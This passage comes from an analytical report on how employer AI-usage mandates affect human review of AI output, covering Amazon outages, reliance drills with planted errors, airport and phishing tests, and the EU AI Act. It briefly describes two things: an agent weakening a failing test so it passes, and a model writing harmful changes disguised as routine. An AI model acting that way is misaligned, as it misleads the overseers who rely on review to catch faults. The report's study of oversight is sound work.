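But the company's point that only one recent incident involved AI is equally weak evidence that the tools are safe. Suppose the meeting reviewed four outages, the number of severe incidents Roytburg gives for that week, and half of all changes at Amazon involve AI. If AI-assisted changes are as risky as others, there is a 31% chance that at most one of the four outages would involve AI. If they are twice as risky, the chance is still 11%. To find out whether AI-assisted changes are riskier, Amazon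 would have to compare incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, over many months and for similar systems.

The outages show that a company with experienced engineers can give an AI agent enough access to delete part of a live service, and that one of its engineers can act on wrong advice from an AI tool. Serious failures can also happen without AI. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took ChatGPT and many other services offline, and was much worse than the one in December. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

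### Why checking matters more at companies that build AI

Staff at AI developers use the models they build to write software, some of which trains, tests or monitors later models. A mistake in that software can affect everyone who uses the next model. Human review is also one safeguard against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves a goal the developers did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a failing test pass might weaken the test instead of fixing the program. A reviewer can catch this by reading the change, but not by checking only whether the tests passed.

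The earlier laboratory experiments may overstate how well people would catch such behaviour, because most of the planted errors were wrong figures or false statements that nobody had tried to disguise. A reviewer who finds 40% of ordinary mistakes might find far fewer harmful changes that a model had written to look routine. But staff at AI developers know their models' weaknesses unusually well, which should help them decide where to look. Developers also use automated tests and monitoring, so a lapse in human review need not lead to harm.

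Heavy use of AI seems to be usual at Anthropic, which has no known usage target. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published by the company in December 2025, draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and records from Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in about 60% of their work, but more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. They preferred to delegate tasks with results that were easy to check, much like the junior developers whom Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed in Brazil. Some worried that they would lose the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude.

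The records also showed that the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input roughly doubled over six months in 2025, from about 10 to about 20. People stepped in less often, but this does not show whether they checked the finished code less carefully. The survey relied on employees' own estimates, and Anthropic sells the tool they were describing. The data are also old for such a fast-changing practice, since they end in August 2025.

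*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Claude Code was generating about 80% of Anthropic's code by March 2026. Orosz found that Claude's website deleted the first words of a prompt if the user began typing before the page finished loading. Anthropic fixed this within three days of his public complaint. He concludes that nobody there had tested the site well enough to notice an obvious fault that affected every paying customer.

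That is possible, but staff may have known about the fault and considered other work more urgent. Orosz also assumes that AI wrote much of the website. Even if it did, people overlooked plenty of website bugs before AI could write code, so we can't tell from this one whether Anthropic's reviewers had become less careful. Orosz himself thinks moving fast and fixing faults later makes good business sense for Anthropic. That may be true for a text box, but it would be a poor policy for code that monitors a model's behaviour.

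OpenAI came closer to a mandate. In February 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, made public a goal that by the end of March its technical staff would turn to an AI agent before opening a code editor for any technical task. He announced no quota or penalty. He also recommended that a human be accountable for all code OpenAI merges, that reviewers hold AI-written code to at least the standard they apply to human-written code, and that authors understand what they submit.

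The experiments on accountability suggest that naming an accountable person should help somewhat, as long as that person has time to read the code and can recognise its faults. OpenAI's recommendations show what its managers wanted, but finding out what its reviewers did would require review records like those that He and colleagues analysed.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed. An engineer who tells an agent to try a different approach has steered it, even if nobody reads the result, and someone may carefully review a change from the other 12%, which agents wrote alone. The figure also doesn't show whether Google DeepMind required its engineers to use AI or they preferred to.

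Among AI developers, Meta has the best-documented requirement, the "AI-driven impact" criterion in its performance reviews. A manager there told Orosz that managers also considered each engineer's token use when comparing performance. High use alone made no difference, but it reflected well on engineers with excellent results, and low use made those with poor results look worse. An engineer who fears a bad review therefore has reason to use more AI, whatever it does to the quality of the work. Meta's automated review system may limit the damage, but its published incident figures do not compare engineers who felt this pressure with those who did not.

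As AI writes more of the code, checking it becomes a larger part of the job. Some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said they no longer wrote code and only reviewed what AI produced, according to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*. In March 2026, Anthropic released an AI tool that looks for bugs in AI-generated code. Such tools can save reviewers time, but a model may miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code that it makes when writing it, and a person who relies on its review would miss them too.

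### What incident reports leave out

Reporters learn about failures, but rarely about the times an AI tool worked or a reviewer caught its mistake. They may also be more likely to hear about failures at companies with unpopular mandates, because annoyed employees have a motive to talk. Suppose a group of 500 companies with mandates and a group of 500 without each have ten serious AI failures a year. If reporters learn of half the failures in the first group and a tenth of those in the second, the public will hear of five failures under mandates and one elsewhere, even though mandates made no difference.

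Many failures also stay hidden. Amazon reviews its operational incidents in an internal process called Correction of Error, and outsiders learned about the December outage from anonymous employees two months later. There are therefore probably more failures than the published cases show, and the share that happens under mandates may be smaller than those cases suggest.

Counting articles or database entries can also overstate the evidence, because several may rely on the same anonymous sources. Most accounts of the December outage go back to the same Financial Times report and Amazon's reply, and some leave out details. Tech Brew wrote that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", but the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Orosz presented the senior sign-off rule as fact, although Amazon denied that it existed. The AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down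 AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI failures, is a copy of a blog post that retells the reported events and draws eight lessons from them.

The employee who called the two outages foreseeable was speaking after they had happened, so that view may reflect hindsight. Whether the warning signs were clear depends partly on how often engineers gave agents similar freedom without trouble. If they gave it 10,000 times and had two small outages, the risk per use was low, though it might still have been too high for a system that handles payments.

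A quiet period after the March reset also wouldn't by itself show that the new rules worked. Companies tend to tighten their rules after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably be better anyway. Amazon could have learned more by introducing the extra reviews at different times on comparable systems and counting the incidents on each.

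## Ways to keep checking effective under a mandate

An employer can measure how well its staff check AI output by planting errors in it and counting how many they find, as airports have long done with baggage screeners. Researchers have tested two other remedies in experiments: having people decide before they see the AI's answer, and giving them only the cases where the AI is unsure. Most organisational remedies, such as senior sign-off or targets for review, are still only proposals. Nobody appears to have tested any remedy by counting the errors that employees catch under an AI mandate.

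### How to plant errors

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose the same for AI in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately worsens an AI tool's output to see whether someone follows its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. This definition excludes errors the person could not have recognised. Missing such an error shows a lack of knowledge, which calls for training in the subject or a different reviewer.

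The organisation first has to choose realistic errors. Mistakes the tool has made before are probably the best source, and they should include omissions, such as a missing safety warning. Hunter and colleagues suggest using both subtle and obvious errors if it is unclear how serious an error must be to matter. They also show that a hidden instruction can make a chatbot produce errors. Given such an instruction, GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, misdiagnosed a heart sound and gave a plausible explanation. This saves work, but errors a model makes on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

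Someone outside the reviewers' team should insert the errors and keep a list of them. In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical mistake. Doctors can suspend the drill if an email is urgent. Where a false answer could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

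For each planted error, the organisation records who reviewed the item and whether they found the error. It should also record false alarms.

The errors that reviewers miss must not reach anyone. Hunter and colleagues suggest that the email software could block sending during a drill and alert the doctor to the mistake as soon as they press send. A software company could similarly prevent anyone from merging a pull request on the list.

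Finally, the reviewers learn how they did. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning and reserving courses for people who keep missing errors. If many people keep missing them, the organisation may need to change the process or stop using the tool. They also recommend talking to staff after each drill, because people may start to distrust good output or switch to unmonitored AI tools online.

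Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results. Other fields have run similar tests for years.

### Results from airports, email security and a crime laboratory

At many airports, software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low have to retrain and pass an exam before they return to the job, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

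Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on planted images are therefore some measure of how well screeners detect real threats.

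Planted images also make screeners look better than they are, since screeners found a larger share of them than of the real items. Some are too easy to spot. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged that about a third contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. An employer that reuses the same planted errors would have the same difficulty.

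It is less clear that planting errors improves checking. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners found more threats when threats were common, and kept some of this advantage when threats became rare again. But phishing tests, in which companies send staff fake scam emails, have had disappointing results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Those who clicked on a fake link saw either training material or, in the control group, an error page. The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

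In an earlier large trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), employees who had received such training later clicked on dangerous links more often than those who had not. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites research on the drawbacks, which include friction with employees, mistrust and fatigue. People who review AI output may respond better to planted errors than busy employees do to fake emails, because finding errors is the reviewers' job. For now, though, there is better evidence that planted errors measure checking than that they improve it.

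Tests can also go unnoticed in complicated work. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, a separate quality team submits mock cases with invented suspects and realistic packaging. Of 973 cases submitted from 2015 to 2018, analysts recognised only 51 as tests, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

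The laboratory's firearms results show why scoring rules matter. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) found that examiners never wrongly matched or excluded a bullet or cartridge case, but answered "inconclusive" in 40% of comparisons that had a definite answer. The laboratory counted these answers as acceptable, partly because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. An employer would similarly have to decide how to score a reviewer who misses the planted error but asks for a second opinion.

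### What 42 out of 60 means

Suppose a company plants 60 errors in its AI-written reports over three months and reviewers find 42 of them, a detection rate of 70%. Another 60 errors would give a somewhat different rate by chance. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 57% to 80% for the true rate. The company can conclude that its reviewers probably miss about 20% to 43% of errors like these, more than the 10% it might have assumed.

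The range accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 60 errors are a fair sample and that whether one is found has little bearing on whether another is. If half of them are the same kind of mistake, or one person reviewed most of them, the true uncertainty is greater.

The company can use the score to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers also found 140 real errors in those three months, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 200 in total and 60 got through. Given the range for the detection rate, the number that got through could be roughly 35 to 105. If real errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only half of them, 140 got through.

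The score is an imprecise measure of any one reviewer's performance. If a reviewer found seven of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener for a rough first indication, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum reliability they recommend for scores that have consequences for the person. A reviewer who checks 20 reports a week, 3% of them with planted errors, would take more than three years to see 100.

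A single score also doesn't show how a mandate affected checking. Suppose the company then doubles its output target and reviewers find 36 of the next 60 errors. The detection rate has fallen by ten points, but the 95% range runs from a 27-point fall to a 7-point rise. The company would need about 350 planted errors in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point fall. It would also have to keep the errors equally hard to find in both periods. In Ho and colleagues' trial, some fake emails fooled 1% or 2% of employees and others fooled more than 30%, a much bigger difference than training made. Even then, the company would need a comparison group to separate the effect of the target from other changes.

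Counting approvals takes less work than planting errors, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose 1,000 items contain 50 errors, and a reviewer who catches 70% of them rejects 35 items and approves 965. Later, the reviewer approves about 982 of 1,000 items. If this is because the AI makes half as many errors, seven or eight get through. If it is because the reviewer now catches only 35% of errors, 32 or 33 get through. Measuring the share of planted errors the reviewer catches would show which explanation is right.

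### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. The simplest design has them record their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design with 199 people, along with one that made them wait for the AI's answer and one that made them ask to see it. Together, the three designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than showing them the AI's answer with an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others.

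Deciding first offers only partial protection. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues did so and still replaced some correct estimates with wrong ones.

Doing the task independently and then comparing the result with the AI's also takes time. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis or a hiring decision, but hardly anyone would write a 20-page report to check an AI's version. A reviewer could instead write down the main figures and conclusions they expect before opening the draft. This variation is untested, and people rushing to meet an output target could defeat it by writing down the first answer that comes to mind.

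### Which cases to give to people

People can also limit their checking to cases where it is likely to help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how to divide cases between people and AI. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned more for accurate answers. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. For example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

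When the AI puts the probability at 90%, its verdict is right 90% of the time. At 50%, its verdict is right only half the time, but people who saw that figure were right 62% of the time. After comparing people's accuracy with the AI's at every probability, the researchers concluded that the AI should decide alone when it puts the probability below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the rest.

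| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Share correct, measured or predicted from the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested every arrangement in the table except leaving everything to the AI, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's probability helped greatly when they decided every case, but added almost nothing when they decided only the uncertain ones.

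People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was uncertain. Athey and colleagues' theory predicts this loss of effort, but here it was too small to justify hiding the AI's assessment. When the AI's rating was confident, people did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Making people decide before they see the AI's assessment might therefore strengthen wrong opinions as well as right ones.

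This suggests that employers with a mandate may be wasting time if they have someone review every piece of AI output. Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code follows a similar principle. But the method requires a reliable probability for each case, and a chatbot's confident tone does not provide one. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust the AI's figures because they knew the right answers. They also treated all mistakes as equally bad. If an AI is 95% sure about each of 1,000 payments and nobody checks them, about 50 will be wrong, which a bank may find unacceptable. The bank could have people check a random sample of the confident cases, which would also show whether the probabilities were still accurate.

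Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still assign some statements to people, though far fewer. It would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. For narrow tasks like this one, human checking may soon add very little unless the checkers have information the AI lacks.

### Changes to how people work

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. At the company they studied, written reviews declined, but the count of merged pull requests did not show this. Nobody has tested such review targets, though, and a quota of comments could produce trivial comments, just as a quota of queries produced trivial queries. The share of planted errors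 that reviewers catch is harder to game because reviewers don't know which errors are planted, provided that the company also counts false alarms.

Protected time for checking directly addresses the shortage of reviewing hours. Nobody appears to have tested it for AI output either, but there is related evidence from airport security. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload found fewer prohibited items after only ten minutes, and their performance then fell faster the longer they worked. Breaks generally help with such tasks. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes, whereas an office worker may have to review AI output all afternoon.

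Employees may need a lot of protected time to check AI output. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. If doing the work by hand would take less than 11 hours, the bank should not use the agent. In that case, an employer that records only the three minutes will not notice that using the agent takes longer.

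Making a named person responsible for each item takes fewer resources. Baltes and colleagues quote a workplace rule that the person who submits a pull request always owns it and may never shift responsibility to AI. Such rules probably help a little, judging by the accountability experiments. But the named person needs the authority to reject the work, or the rule will only establish who gets blamed.

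Senior sign-off, which Amazon reportedly planned for AI-assisted code, adds a more experienced reader but can create a queue. Suppose a senior engineer can review an average of ten changes a day. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives these average times from submission to decision:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
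| 8 | half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 11 | no stable average: the queue keeps growing |

When output rises from 8 changes to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, people wait four times as long for sign-off. The senior engineer will then be under pressure to approve changes quickly, and authors may check less carefully because someone else will look later. Limiting sign-off to changes that could do serious harm would keep the queue short. No one has published a test of whether sign-off increases the share of AI errors caught.

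Automated reviewers don't get tired, and a company can test them on thousands of planted errors without taking up anyone's time. They add the most to human checking when they catch errors that people miss. If a person and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same ones. Companies should therefore test the person and the AI reviewer on the same planted errors and count those that both miss.

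Employers can also let staff decline to use AI for a task. Huang and colleagues' model supports this for people who do a task well but check AI output badly. Lowering a usage target is a weaker version of this. At the medical-device company, it mainly reduced pointless queries. Neither the model nor the company's data show how many errors people would catch if they were free to refuse AI. Planted errors could also help show which tasks staff have good reason to do without AI.

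Developers and consultants have suggested many smaller measures. Developers quoted by Baltes and colleagues mention refusing pull requests of more than 500 lines and requiring authors to review their own code first and explain it to colleagues in person. Leigh Coney, a consultant, told American Banker that companies could rotate reviewers between teams or appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for missed errors. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, which could identify those who are confident but often wrong. More time alone may not fix that problem. These ideas are plausible and easy to try, but there are no measured results for any of them.

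### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, including employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

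Neither article requires a minimum detection rate, a minimum time for each check or planted errors. Hunter and colleagues argue that the Act might lead companies to test for over-reliance, but a company could choose other ways to comply. The word "authority" may matter more under a mandate. An employer that penalised recruiters for rejecting an AI's ranking of applicants would struggle to argue that they had real authority to override it.

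The duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The listed uses include recruitment, promotion or dismissal decisions, assigning tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. An AI tool that rates job applicants, like the one Dell'Acqua gave to recruiters, would normally be covered. An AI system that an employer uses to judge how well staff are meeting its mandate might also be covered, though a simple count of log-ins probably would not. The list also includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, except when the purpose is to detect fraud.

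Most work that employers now require people to do with AI falls outside these duties. Writing ordinary business software, drafting emails and marketing copy, summarising meetings and preparing sales visits are not high-risk uses in themselves. Even in a listed area, a tool that performs only a narrow or preparatory task may be exempt, unless it profiles people. An employer can therefore require 200 queries a month for such work without any duty under Articles 14 or 26 to ensure that someone competent checks the answers. Other rules may still apply, such as a lawyer's duties to the court or a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but many take effect only after an error has done harm.
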